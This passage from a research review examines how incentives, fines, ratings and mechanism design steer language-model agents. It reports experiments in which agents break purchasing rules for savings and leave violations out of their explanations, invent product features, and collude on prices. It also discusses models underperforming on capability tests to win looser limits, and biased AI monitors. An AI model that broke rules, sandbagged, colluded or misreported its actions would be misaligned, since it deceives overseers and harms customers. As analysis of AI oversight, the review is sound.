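Later models look more coherent. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, which included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the right to own property. Larger models were more decisive and less likely to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. In the largest, the chance of such a cycle was below 1%. The researchers presented the options in both orders and combined the answers. This averages out any habit of choosing the first option, but an agent at work usually sees its options in only one order.

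Some inconsistencies remain even when the order and wording are fixed. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) held both fixed for seven models and found patterns that no single ranking with random errors could explain. In one example, GPT-OSS 20B had to decide whom a runaway car should hit. It chose to hit a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly favoured hitting the old woman rather than the athlete. A mixture of several consistent rankings often predicted the models' choices better, as if a model switched between rankings.

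These findings conflict less than they seem to. Mazeika and colleagues counted cycles in models' preferences and found the fewest in the largest models. Chawla and colleagues studied models with at most 35 billion parameters and used a stricter test, which also considers how often a model chooses each option. If an agent does switch between rankings, a sanction has to outweigh the gain from a violation under every ranking. A sanction based on the agent's average preferences might deter it only most of the time.

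Inconsistency is also a problem for agents that bid on a user's behalf. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked six models for numerical judgements about people's preferences for flights, apartments and hotels. No single set of values could reproduce the answers. A second-price auction gives an agent a reason to bid what an item is worth to its user, but that is hard to do if the agent's estimate keeps changing.

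Developers could try to train these contradictions away. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) suggests penalising a model for inconsistent choices while holding its assigned role fixed. Bergemann and colleagues accept that measured preferences can depend on the prompt, and say their results can be read as applying to a given prompt. That would make a regulator's job harder, because each firm writes its own prompts and can change them at any time.

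### Preferences that don't motivate

Even a coherent set of preferences may have little effect on how an agent works. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, had seven models choose between outcomes such as saving lives in different countries. The resulting rankings predicted about 94% of the choices set aside for testing. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a supposed competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the entry won.

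A panel of language models compared the entries without knowing which outcome was at stake. It chose the entry written for the writing model's favoured outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could write both better and worse entries. Those written after a direct appeal for effort won 76.8% of comparisons, while those written for a sponsor who promised to fund something harmful won only 40.5% of comparisons against entries with no sponsor.

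The link between a model's preferences and its effort may depend on the task. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that models' persistence in a task leading to a donation varied with the recipient. Still, a designer who offered a model a reward it said it valued could easily see no improvement.

A regulator might learn more about the sanction it needs by watching agents in a realistic simulated market than by questioning them. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) studied three games in which private gain conflicts with the good of the group. Preferences measured with standard economic tests did not consistently predict how models played, but a description fitted to a model's play in one game helped predict its play in the others.

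### How agents react to fines and ratings

*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested how twelve models reacted to fines. Each model worked as a company's purchasing agent and was told to consider cost and delivery time. An environmental regulation required certified suppliers for purchases above $1,000. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800, so breaking the rule saved $2,400.

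In some trials, a model received only the rule. In others, it also learned that an audit was unlikely and that the fine was $2,400. Even certain detection would only have cancelled the saving, so an agent that cared about nothing except money would have broken the rule. The researchers also tried a more neutral wording, which mentioned a regulation covering such purchases without saying what it required. These are the percentages of purchases in which four of the models complied:

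| Model | "Requires", no fine mentioned | "Requires", small and unlikely fine | Neutral wording, no fine mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100 | 100 | 96 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100 | 100 | 60 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100 | 34 | 40 |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | 83 | 62 | 19 |

Each figure rests on at most 25 trials, so small differences mean little. Gemini's fall from 100% to 34% is too large to dismiss, and its compliance returned to 100% when an audit was likely and the fine was $7,200. Becker's formula explains why the large fine worked better than the small one, but not why Gemini complied when nobody had mentioned a fine. The small fine seems to have made breaking the rule something Gemini could pay for, much as parents in a well-known daycare study picked up their children late more often once the daycare charged for lateness. For some agents, then, a sanction that is too small leads to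 less compliance than no sanction.

GPT-OSS-120B followed the rule with or without the small fine, which is good for compliance but means a designer can't do much with the fine. Other agents responded strongly to news of enforcement. With the neutral wording and the small fine, telling Grok that a similar company had been caught and fined raised its compliance from 8% to 92%. But with the same wording and fine, no model complied more than 9% of the time when a user pressed it with an urgent deadline.

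The company paid the fines in this experiment, and the agents had instructions to save it money. Their reactions show that an agent can respond to a fine without self-interest, by treating its owner's costs as part of its task. This is consistent with Kolt's claim that agents lack self-interest.

Ratings are another common way to discipline sellers. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated a marketplace in which language models wrote product listings. Even when told to be honest, competing sellers invented 63–80% of the features they added. The platform couldn't check the features, so it lowered a seller's star rating when buyers complained unusually often, and a lower rating meant fewer sales.

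The lower rating alone barely changed what the agents wrote. They invented far fewer features when software also showed them a short note after each drop in their rating, telling them to reconsider what might have hurt their rating and sales. When the agents kept a memory of the lesson, the rate at which they invented features fell by about 60 percentage points in the two models that had lied most, and by 17 and 34 points in the other two. A generic note shown at the same moments had almost no effect. Without the memory, agents went back to inventing features once their ratings recovered. A platform using this method would need sellers to install the note, because the note is part of the seller's software, not the rating system.

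Agents can also be poor at punishing one another. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) describes a game in which participants contribute tokens to a common pool and can pay to penalise others. This option raised final contributions by about twelve tokens among people but lowered them slightly among language models. The models often penalised the wrong participants, including conspicuous contributors, so the result may reflect bad enforcement as much as indifference to penalties.

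### Choosing agents instead of changing them

Even if agents respond only partly to an incentive, it can still change which agents get the work. Yang and colleagues' rating system protected buyers partly because sellers with low ratings lost business even if they kept lying. Owners can similarly choose between models before deployment. Across all the wordings and fines that Okamoto and colleagues tried, compliance ranged from 43.5% for one model to 89.5% for another. Replacing the first model with the second would roughly double compliance without changing how either behaves.

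Suppose one purchasing agent breaks the rule in 55 of every 100 purchases and another breaks it in 10. Each violation saves the owner $2,400, and inspectors catch one in four. A fine of $7,200 then costs the owner an average of $1,800 per violation, so the less compliant agent is still more profitable. A fine of $12,000 raises the average cost to $3,000, so each violation loses the owner $600 and the more compliant agent becomes more profitable. The average fine per violation must still exceed what the violation saves, but only the owner has to understand the fine.

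The owner also has to know which agents comply. Okamoto and colleagues found that neither standard benchmarks nor developers' descriptions of how they trained their models predicted compliance, so the owner would have to test for it directly. Selection can't avoid a weakness that every available model shares, such as the response to an urgent deadline. It favours agents that avoid detection as well as agents that obey. Mistral Small and Qwen 3.5 Flash were among the four most compliant models, but when they broke the rule, they were the most likely to leave the violation out of their explanation.

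Selection also happens without a regulator. In the pricing simulations by Fish and colleagues, models that avoided price wars kept prices high. A firm that tried several models and kept the most profitable one might well end up with a model like this, even if nobody at the firm had thought about collusion.

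## What has been proved about steering AI agents through incentives?

Economists have to assume that an agent has settled aims and pursues them well before they can prove what incentives could get it to do. Researchers have found less consistency than this in language models. Two papers from 2026 seem to give opposite answers, but both can be right because they make different assumptions about what a reward can depend on. Bergemann and colleagues prove that a designer who can hand out rewards freely can sometimes get any behaviour they want from agents without knowing the agents' aims. Huang, Tharas and colleagues, in *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*, argue that some losses will remain under any realistic rules.

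### What an agent can hide

An auctioneer doesn't know what the painting is worth to Carol, but knows what she can do, which is bid. The designer of rules for AI agents may not even know what the agents can do. Bergemann and colleagues therefore describe each agent by its "type", which consists of its preferences, the actions it can take, and the information it has or will receive about the world. The agent knows its own type, but the designer has only a rough idea of which types are likely.

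An agent can misstate its preferences in any direction, but it can only understate its abilities. A model that can write a difficult program can fail a test of that ability on purpose, but a model that can't write the program can't pass. A "report" in this theory can be an answer to a question, a test score, a record from a trial period or anything else that the designer responds to before deploying the agent.

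The agent first reports a type, and the mechanism returns a plan for each situation the agent might meet. The agent then learns which situation it is in and acts. Its reward depends on both the report and the action.

Myerson's revelation principle holds in this setting, so the designer only needs to consider rules under which each agent does best by reporting its type honestly and then following the plan. It holds because an agent that can pass for a less able one under these rules could already have imitated it under the rules they replace.

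The designer has to secure honesty and obedience together, because an agent may gain from lying and disobeying even when it would lose from doing either alone. Suppose an agent gets a utility of 5 for reporting honestly and following the plan, 4 for lying and then following the plan, 4 for reporting honestly and then ignoring it, and 7 for lying and then ignoring it. The agent will lie and ignore the plan, but a designer who checked each kind of cheating separately would miss this.

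### Correcting a bias

In most of Bergemann and colleagues' examples, the best action matches some fact about the world, called the state, which the agent can see and the designer can't. The state might be how much of a drug a patient needs. If the true state is 0.4, the designer wants an action of 0.4. But the agent has a bias of 0.2, meaning that it prefers an action 0.2 higher than the state:

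agent's payoff = −(action − state − bias)²

Left alone, it chooses 0.6. Now suppose the designer estimates the bias and adds this reward:

reward = −2 × estimated bias × action

With a correct estimate of 0.2, the reward is −0.4 times the action, so higher actions cost the agent more.

| Action | Agent's own payoff | Reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −0.09 | −0.12 | −0.21 |
| 0.4 | −0.04 | −0.16 | −0.20 |
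| 0.5 | −0.01 | −0.20 | −0.21 |
| 0.6 | 0 | −0.24 | −0.24 |

The agent now does best by choosing 0.4, which is what the designer wanted. In general, it chooses the state plus its bias minus the designer's estimate of that bias. With an estimate of 0.1, it would choose 0.5. The designer needs to observe the action and estimate the bias, but doesn't need to know the state, because the same reward corrects the agent in every state.

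That works because the agent errs by the same amount in the same direction every time. It would fail for an agent that gains 1 from releasing a faulty batch of medicine and 1 from holding back a sound one. To get this agent to release sound batches, the designer must reward each release by at least 1, but then it will release the faulty ones too. No reward that depends only on the action can get it to release just the sound ones. Bergemann and colleagues give a general test: if the agent would gain in total by swapping the actions the plan assigns to different situations, no such reward can get it to follow the plan. When the numbers of types, situations and actions are finite, a computer can quickly check whether rewards can get the agent to follow a given plan, but finding the best plan is harder.

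Bergemann and colleagues consider getting the estimate of the agent's bias from a weaker AI monitor, which can't do the task but can detect the bias, perhaps by reading the agent's written reasoning. The monitor may be biased too. If it prefers actions that are 0.1 too high, it can report the agent's bias as 0.1 instead of 0.2, and the agent will choose 0.5, exactly the action the monitor prefers.

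Their solution is to make false reports increase the monitor's own loss. The designer allows two extreme actions, such as 1.8 and −0.8, in addition to the ordinary ones between 0 and 1, and sets the rewards so that the agent picks an extreme action only after a false report. Suppose the state is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If the monitor understates the bias by 0.1, the agent chooses 1.8 whenever the state is above 0.9. The monitor's average loss is then about 0.056, compared with 0.01 if it reports truthfully, so it reports the truth. The designer only needs to know a limit on how large the monitor's bias could be.

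The proof assumes that the monitor sees the agent's bias perfectly. A monitor that reported 0.1 by mistake would cause the same extreme actions as one that lied. The designer also has to leave a very bad action available, which would be hard to defend if the action were a drug dose.

### When it helps to ask

Developers often control a deployed agent through permissions. Bergemann and colleagues study a cap on the agent's action, which might represent a spending limit. An agent with an upward bias of 0.1 should have a cap of 0.9. This cap takes effect only when the state is above 0.8. Those states average 0.9, so the cap is right on average when it applies. By the same reasoning, an agent with a bias of 0.4 should have a cap of 0.6.

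Suppose there are two kinds of agent, and the less able kind can't take any action above 0.8. The designer would like to set these caps:

| | Less able agent | More able agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Abler agents are less biased** | bias 0.4, cap 0.6 | bias 0.1, cap 0.9 |
| **Abler agents are more biased** | bias 0.1, cap 0.8 | bias 0.4, cap 0.6 |

If more able agents are less biased, the designer can ask agents their types and do as well as if they had already known them. A more able agent gets a looser cap by showing what it can do, and a less able agent can't show the same ability.

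If more able agents are more biased, asking agents how able they are doesn't help. The more able agent would claim to be the less able one to get a cap of 0.8 instead of 0.6. The designer can do no better than to give both the same cap, about 0.71 if the two kinds are equally common. When bias neither rises nor falls steadily with ability, the best rule gives some agents a common cap and relaxes it for those that prove they are able enough to be trusted.

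The leading AI companies already tie deployment to the results of capability tests. If more capable models face tighter limits, any model whose goals are better served by looser limits has an incentive to score low. The theory does not establish whether more capable models are more biased, which is an empirical question.

Asking agents also doesn't help when they are all equally able, since any of them can then pass for any other. As long as no bias is too large, one cap for everyone is again best. Suppose half the agents have a bias of 0.31 plus some amount and the other half have a bias of 0.31 minus that amount. Once the amount passes about 0.22, increasing it slightly lowers the designer's expected loss, because the cap restrains the very biased agents while the others use their freedom well. Greater certainty about agents' biases, which research into what models want might provide, is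 therefore not always an improvement if the average bias stays the same.

### Agents that check one another

A designer who can't check an agent's report against the facts may be able to check it against another agent's report. In an example adapted from Bergemann and colleagues, two of a company's agents each test the same batch of medicine. Half of all batches are sound and pass both tests. A faulty batch passes one test and fails the other, and each agent is equally likely to see the failure. The company wants both agents to release sound batches and hold faulty ones, but each agent always prefers to release.

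An agent that sees a fail knows that the other saw a pass. An agent that sees a pass thinks there is a two-thirds chance that the other did too. Because what an agent has seen affects what it expects from its partner, the designer can score each report by how well it predicts the partner's report:

| | Partner reports a pass | Partner reports a fail |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent reports a pass** | 7/9 | 1/9 |
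| **Agent reports a fail** | 1 | −1 |

If its partner is honest, an agent that saw a pass expects a score of 5/9 for reporting a pass and 1/3 for reporting a fail. An agent that saw a fail expects 1 for reporting a fail and 7/9 for reporting a pass. Honest reporting raises the expected score by 2/9 in both cases.

The designer then adds a reward that exactly cancels the agent's liking for releases, and an infinite penalty for any action other than the recommended one, which in effect prohibits every other action. In other settings, an agent might still gain by lying, so the designer multiplies the scores. If an agent could gain 10 by lying and honesty raises its score by 2/9, multiplying the scores by more than 45 makes honesty the better choice.

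Bergemann and colleagues prove that a designer can use this method to get agents to follow any plan they can carry out, provided agents of different types have different beliefs about one another. The multiplier can be as large as the designer needs because the rewards are free and unlimited. Rewards in training can be free and unlimited too, but fines are limited by how much money an owner has.

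Bergemann and colleagues present the result as a benchmark. It requires the designer to know what every type of agent believes about the others, which is demanding, and it guarantees only that honesty is one equilibrium. The scores in the table also allow an equilibrium in which one agent always reports a pass, its partner always reports a fail, and the company holds every batch. Neither agent can raise its score by changing its own report. Bergemann and colleagues leave preventing collusion to future work. They cite experiments in which a related scoring method recovered most of the accuracy that language models had lost through training to deceive.

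A designer can also tie agents' rewards together without asking them anything. Suppose two agents have biases of 0.2 and −0.2, so that in a state of 0.4 they choose 0.6 and 0.2. The designer penalizes each of them by 4.5 times the square of the gap between their actions. They now choose 0.42 and 0.38, and a larger multiplier would bring them closer to 0.4. Bergemann and colleagues extend this to any pair of opposing biases, as long as the designer knows how one bias depends on the other. Without that knowledge, the penalty can fail completely. Two agents that both had a bias of 0.2 would both choose 0.6 and incur no penalty.

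### Situations a rule can't tell apart

Huang and colleagues start from the economics of incomplete contracts. A contract is incomplete if it doesn't distinguish between all the situations that call for different behaviour. The parties may not have foreseen a situation, may have found it too expensive to write down, or may be unable to prove to a court what they both saw happen. Huang and colleagues name *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield, 2019) as the closest earlier use of the idea in AI. That paper draws parallels between aligning an AI system and problems that law and economics had studied in contracts between people.

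In the earlier example, two agents add entries to a shared database. On a normal day, the entries are worth a combined 10 to the agents if both publish immediately, and 6 if either stops to check. On a day when someone is planting false data, the entries are worth 6 if both agents check and 0 otherwise. The agents can see which kind of day it is, but the rules can't refer to it. If the two kinds of day are equally common, requiring both agents to always check yields 6 on average, and requiring them to always publish immediately yields 5. Making the right choice each day would yield 8.

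Huang and colleagues call a group of situations "incontractible" when the rules treat them all alike but no single combination of actions is best in every one. The "cooperation gap" is the difference between the best possible total payoff and the total in the best equilibrium that self-interested agents can reach under the rules. Theorem 6 shows that, under an assumption called Property 5, the average gap is above zero for every set of rules the designer could choose. By Corollary 7, the gap also can't shrink towards zero as the designer chooses better rules.

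Their remedy is to build agents that care about others:

agent's aim = own payoff + λ × everyone's total payoff

A self-interested agent has a λ of zero. If λ is high enough and the agents can tell the situations apart, the best combination of actions becomes an equilibrium. In the database example, the agents would publish on normal days and check on the others without a rule requiring it. If the agents couldn't tell which kind of day it was, caring about the total wouldn't help. It also matters that all the agents care, because a single selfish one can exploit the rest and even cause a collapse, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge.

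### How much the proof assumes

Property 5 assumes most of what Theorem 6 concludes. It requires that, under every set of rules the designer can choose, there is some chance of a situation in which no best combination of actions is an equilibrium. Every equilibrium then falls short of the best, and in all other situations an equilibrium can at most match it. The average shortfall must therefore be above zero, as Theorem 6 states.

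How much the theorem matters therefore depends on whether Property 5 is realistic, and the property can fail even when the rules can't tell two situations apart. Suppose the designer of the database pays both agents a large bonus whenever they act alike. Both publishing and both checking are then equilibria on every kind of day. The rules still can't tell the days apart, but the cooperation gap is zero because it counts only the best equilibrium in each situation. Selfish agents might well settle on the wrong equilibrium, but the theorem doesn't cover that risk.

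Huang and colleagues do prove Property 5 for two more specific cases. In one, an agent can gain by defecting, and the evidence is the same whether it defects or not. The rules must give it the same reward or penalty either way, so it defects. In the other, the designer can see the defection, but the limit on rewards and penalties is smaller than the gain from defecting, so the rules can't meet the deterrence condition for a governance graph.

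Both proofs are sound and cover many real markets. But neither depends on rules that treat two different situations as the same, since each works even if there is only one situation. They show that a designer can't deter what they can't detect or can't afford to punish. The original abstract of *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* says that "no realistic mechanism" can remove the loss. The version listed by ICML, a machine-learning conference, has "no common mechanism" instead, which is closer to what the proofs support.

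Corollary 7 follows from Property 5 if there are finitely many situations and actions and if agents don't randomise in equilibrium. The proof finds a lower bound on the average loss by multiplying the probability of the rarest situation by the smallest loss from any combination of actions that isn't best. The first condition ensures that this probability and loss are both above zero and that neither depends on the rules. In the database example, each kind of day has a probability of one half and the smallest loss is 4, so the bound is 2. Agents that randomised but usually landed on the best combination could lose less than the bound on average, so that case would need a separate argument.

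### What the experiments add

Huang and colleagues tested their ideas on five language models, using scenarios from GT-HarmBench, a collection of AI safety dilemmas written as games. Some were prisoner's dilemmas, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does. Others were stag hunts, in which cooperating pays only if the other player cooperates too. To make contracts incomplete, the researchers added a choice between high and low effort that no contract could see. Models played with no contract, with an agreement that nobody enforced, or with one that software enforced. A prompt told some to maximise their own payoff and others to maximise the group's total, and a third set had no instruction about either. These are the average percentages of games that ended in the best possible outcome:

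| | Selfish prompt | Neither prompt | Prosocial prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, no contract | 0.0 | 9.2 | 99.5 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, unenforced | 10.4 | 88.7 | 100.0 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, enforced | 38.9 | 87.3 | 99.9 |
| Stag hunt, no contract | 15.1 | 28.1 | 100.0 |
| Stag hunt, unenforced | 16.7 | 94.4 | 99.5 |
| Stag hunt, enforced | 32.1 | 82.4 | 97.7 |

Huang and colleagues emphasise the gap of 60 to 70 percentage points between selfish and prosocial agents under enforced contracts. Without the hidden effort, the gap was only 16 points and could have been due to chance. But the middle column is more relevant to models that nobody has told to be selfish. The agents in that column reached the best outcome in more than four out of five games with an enforced contract. They did at least as well without enforcement, which suggests that the agreement helped them more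 than the penalties did.

The percentages also make the selfish agents' losses look larger than they were, because they count any outcome short of the best as a complete failure. Here is one game that fits the paper's payoff formulas, after a contract has forced both players to cooperate:

| | B works hard | B slacks |
|---|---|---|
| **A works hard** | 16, 16 | 13, 18 |
| **A slacks** | 18, 13 | 12, 12 |

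The best total is 32, when both players work hard, but each would gain 2 by slacking while the other worked hard. With the contract, the best equilibrium has one player working and the other slacking, for a total of 31. Without it, both would slack, for a total of 8. The contract can therefore recover 23 of the 24 points that would otherwise be lost to self-interest. This proportion is the same in every prisoner's dilemma built from these formulas.

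Selfish models did worse than that. Under enforced contracts, they earned 63% of what prosocial models earned without any contract in the prisoner's dilemma, and 87% in the stag hunt. Hidden effort alone can't easily explain the 37% shortfall in the prisoner's dilemma. Many of the contracts that models wrote didn't secure cooperation, and two copies of the same model have no obvious way to agree on which should do the hard work.

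A second set of experiments adapted GovSim, a simulation in which five agents fish from a shared lake for up to 12 months. The lake holds at most 100 tons of fish. In the simpler version, the fish left after each month's catch double, up to that limit, so each agent can take 10 tons a month indefinitely. Replacing five selfish agents with five prosocial ones raised the total catch by about 120 tons, out of a possible 600 in the simpler version, and made the fish last about four months longer. Unenforced agreements added about 30 tons to the total catch.

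Enforced contracts did no better than no contract, and in the simpler version they reduced the catch by about 28 tons. The models wrote limits that were far too strict and seldom revised them. For example, one contract limited each agent to 1.5 tons a month until the lake's fish stock recovered to 75 tons. A perfect contract was possible in the simpler version, so the result is evidence that these models are poor at designing mechanisms, not that mechanisms can't work.

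A more basic problem is that the fishing experiment can't distinguish agents that care about the group from agents that expect the group's catch as their reward. The prompt told prosocial agents that if they caught 10 fish and the others caught 40, they would "get 50 as reward". A reward based on the group's total is itself an incentive, one that a mechanism designer might well choose. The simulation recorded each agent's own catch as its payoff, but the agents had no way of knowing that.

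In a small test with one model, Grok 4.1 Fast, Huang and colleagues also found that the model broke its contract less often when it expected enforcement. They changed only that expectation and kept the contract the same. In the two-player games, the model broke the contract in 4% of its decisions when it expected enforcement and 27% when it didn't. In the fishing game, the figures were 51% and 85%.

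### Why both results can be true

Bergemann and colleagues describe how a designer's influence over agents depends on what the rewards can be based on. If the designer can measure neither the action nor the state, rewards are useless. If the designer can measure both exactly and can set any reward, they can get the agents to do anything the agents are able to do. Most real cases lie between these extremes. The reward that corrected a bias of 0.2 needed an exact measure of the action. If the designer had seen only whether the action was above or below 0.7, the agent would have received the same reward for 0.6 as for 0.4 and could have kept choosing 0.6. Huang and colleagues study what happens when rewards can't distinguish between actions like these or can't be large enough to matter.

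A designer who can't tell two situations apart can sometimes learn which one holds from the agents' choices. Maskin's energy authority used its grid to learn the state from what Alice and Bob chose. Peer scoring uses the same idea. Huang and colleagues acknowledge a similar objection to the theory of incomplete contracts, which Maskin and Jean Tirole raised in 1999. Maskin and Tirole argued that if the parties can forecast their payoffs and commit not to renegotiate, it may not matter that they can't describe every situation in advance. Other economists replied that real parties do renegotiate, and that some situations are too complex for such schemes.

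Neither side of that debate has a solution for cases where only one agent has the relevant information. If the two database agents both know what kind of day it is, a designer may be able to get them to reveal it. But if only one agent knows how much effort it made, and the results don't reveal it, no method of scoring reports will help. The designer must then find a better measure or an agent that wants to make the effort.

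Both papers also assume a designer who applies the announced rules. According to a commentary on the blog Knowledge Problem, the designer in Bergemann and colleagues' theory starts with fixed beliefs, and no one in it is responsible for revising the rules when conditions change. Electricity markets, by contrast, usually have an operator who can revise the rules.

The objective is also fixed in advance. For Bergemann and colleagues, it is the payoff of a single human. For Huang and colleagues, it is the total payoff of the participating agents. The choice of objective can matter more than the rules. The pricing agents that kept prices high were raising the total payoff of the firms in the market. Agents whose objectives included one another's profits would have even more reason to keep prices high, unless those objectives also included their customers' payoffs.

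## What have experiments with designed incentives shown?

The pricing agents described earlier had no regulator, but Pierucci and colleagues gave similar agents one when they tested their governance graph. Their simulated market follows the Cournot model, in which firms choose how much to produce and prices fall as total output rises. The market has two firms and two products, and each firm can make one of the products more cheaply than its rival.

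Suppose a unit costs a firm 40 if it is the firm's cheap product and 50 if it is the other one, and each product's price is 100 minus half its total output. The firms could behave in several ways:

| | Units of cheap product | Units of other product | Price | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compete | 47 | 27 | 63 | 1,444 |
| Divide the market | 60 | 0 | 70 | 1,800 |
| Both cut output | 35 | 25 | 70 | 1,550 |

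In a single round, the Nash equilibrium is for the firms to compete. If they divide the market instead, each has a monopoly on one product and earns about 25% more, while customers pay 70 instead of 63. A firm could then gain another 200 in one round by selling some of its rival's product, but the rival could retaliate in the next round.

The agents couldn't talk to each other. Each saw up to 30 rounds of past prices, quantities and profits, kept notes for itself, and had instructions to maximise its firm's long-run profit. GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash each played against a copy of itself and against each of the others. Each of these six pairings had 15 runs under every set of rules.

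Ninety runs had no governance. In another 90, each agent's instructions included a written ban on collusion. In the last 90, the governance graph was in force, with fines of 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit.

Pierucci and colleagues scored each run from tier 0 (no evidence of collusion) to tier 4 (severe). The score depends on how much each firm specialised in one product and how much one firm dominated each product, compared with the competitive outcome. The divided market in the example would be tier 4.

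| | No governance | Written ban | Governance graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean tier | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Mild collusion (tier 1) | 11.1% | 11.1% | 47.8% |
| Moderate (tier 2) | 17.8% | 20.0% | 27.8% |
| Strong (tier 3) | 21.1% | 24.4% | 18.9% |
| Severe (tier 4) | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

The graph lowered the mean tier in all six configurations. If it had no effect, all six would move in the same direction by chance about 1 time in 32.

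The threat of sanctions alone was not enough to deter the agents. The software intervened in 81 of the 90 governed runs, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions. If the agents had calculated like Becker's offenders, a large enough sanction would have deterred them from the start, and the software would rarely have had to impose it. More likely, they changed course after a warning or a fine.

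### Why the written ban barely helped

Under the ban, firms could not coordinate their output, leave products to each other or restrict production to raise prices. The ban included a warning that someone might be monitoring them but no penalty, and Pierucci and colleagues blame its failure on the lack of a penalty.

That may be right, but the ban had other weaknesses. It also required each firm to choose the quantities that maximised its own profit. The prompt's other instructions were to try many allocations and settle on one once the agent was confident that no other would earn more. An agent could follow these instructions and end up dividing the market, with no reason to think it had stopped competing. The ban also didn't specify how much specialisation was too much. Some is normal, since a competing firm in the example makes nearly twice as much of its cheap product as of the other.

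The ban's effect also varied between models. When each model played against a copy of itself, the ban lowered the mean tier from 3.20 to 2.40 for Grok-4 Fast but raised it from 2.93 to 3.60 for GPT-5 Mini. Pierucci and colleagues compared several versions of the graph in this market before choosing one for the final runs, but they used a single fixed text for the ban, so a better-worded ban might have done more. Okamoto and colleagues found that a small change of wording made a large difference to some of the purchasing agents they tested.

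### Was it the fines or the notices?

The fines were large enough to matter to a firm that cared only about profit. In the example, dividing the market earns a firm an extra 356 a round, and a 35% fine on its profit of 1,800 would cost it 630. That fine would deter the firm if the software imposed it in at least 57% of rounds, and a 100% fine would do so in at least 20%.

But the firms under the graph received information and advice as well as fines. Before every decision, each agent read a notice that gave both firms' standings, listed what the regulator was watching for, and warned of penalties. Firms in trouble also received advice to "diversify across commodities" in order to recover. An agent that followed this advice would get a lower collusion score even if it gave no weight to money.

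The experiment can't separate these effects, because no group of agents received the notices without the fines, or the fines without the advice. Pierucci and colleagues varied some features, including how prominent the fines were, while choosing the final version of the graph, but they don't report those results. One of their sample notices suggests that the text might matter by itself. In round 25, a firm received a notice that it faced a penalty rate of 100% of profits, although it had last been penalised in round 11. Yang and colleagues' sellers also changed their behaviour much more when a short note accompanied a lower rating.

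Which part worked matters a great deal to a regulator who can fine firms but can't insert advice into their software, though it may not matter to a designer who controls the agents' prompts.

### What the collusion score misses

The program that looks for violations uses some of the same measures as the collusion score, so firms that learn to avoid penalties will tend to score better whether or not customers benefit.

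The last row of the first table shows how firms could keep prices high and still score tier 0. Both firms cut their output but continue to make both products. Customers pay 70, as they would in a divided market, and each firm earns more than it would by competing. The score would be tier 0 because the firms are less specialised than competitors would be, and neither dominates a product as much. The program also looks for firms whose quantities stay very similar or move together, so it might catch some versions of this scheme. Average total profits per run fell from 79,829 to 66,815 under the graph, but fines also reduce profits.

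*Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) cites this experiment as proof that curbing such collusion requires strict enforcement. The experiment compared only one carefully chosen package of rules with one ban, which is too little evidence for that claim. The paper also correctly notes that such experiments use very restricted markets, often with only two agents.

### Training a solver and an auditor together

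Designers can also apply incentives during training. In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) apply Becker's reasoning to two models, a solver that answers questions and an auditor that decides which answers to challenge. Both learn from rewards, so the designer can no longer set the probability of detection directly.

Suppose the solver gains 3 from a persuasive wrong answer and loses 12 if it is caught. It benefits from cheating if the auditor checks fewer than a quarter of answers. Suppose the auditor gains 10 for each wrong answer it catches and loses 2 for each check. It benefits from checking only if more than a fifth of answers are wrong. If the solver became completely honest, the auditor would stop checking, and the solver would have a reason to cheat again.

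In this example's only equilibrium, the solver is wrong a fifth of the time and the auditor checks a quarter of the time. Doubling the penalty to 24 would halve the checking but leave the share of wrong answers unchanged. To reduce wrong answers, a designer would have to make checking easier or reward the auditor more for catching errors. This complicates the advice to make sanctions large, at least when inspectors also respond to incentives.

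Agarwal and colleagues point out that training might not settle at this equilibrium anyway, because models learn gradually. They therefore add a controller that keeps changing the rewards. They tested it on programming problems with Qwen2.5-Coder, a small model with 7 billion parameters. The solver could write a program or abstain, and the auditor could write a test that it expected the program to fail. After each block of training, the controller measured the results and chose the next set of rewards from a list of eight, favouring those that had worked well but still trying others.

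On problems held back from training, the solver's error rate fell from 61.9% to 28.6%. That final rate was 52% lower than the 59.8% reached by the best of the comparison methods, which used fixed rewards. On 400 problems from LiveCodeBench, a separate programming test, the solver's error rate was 56.75%, which was 32% lower than the 84% for a solver trained with a fixed reward for correctness.

Much of the improvement on LiveCodeBench came from declining to answer. The solver with the fixed reward was right on at most 16% of the problems, and the solver with changing rewards was right on fewer. The solver with changing rewards must therefore have abstained, or run out of space, on more than a quarter of the problems. When it did answer, it was right more often than any other solver. Users who can't check the answers might well prefer it, but users who can easily test each program might not.

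On LiveCodeBench, the new method also did worse than the untrained model by the researchers' own measure. That measure gives 1 for a correct answer that the auditor leaves alone, 0.5 for a wrong answer that it catches, 0.1 for an abstention, and −1 for a wrong answer that it misses. Replacing caught errors with abstentions therefore lowers the score. Agarwal and colleagues suggest recalibrating the values for harder problems. They also trained each version only once, so luck may account for part of the difference between methods.

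### Which rules get selfish agents to cooperate?

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several mechanisms on the same agents. Six language models played four games in which everyone gains if all cooperate, but each player is tempted not to. The researchers told every model to maximise its own points.

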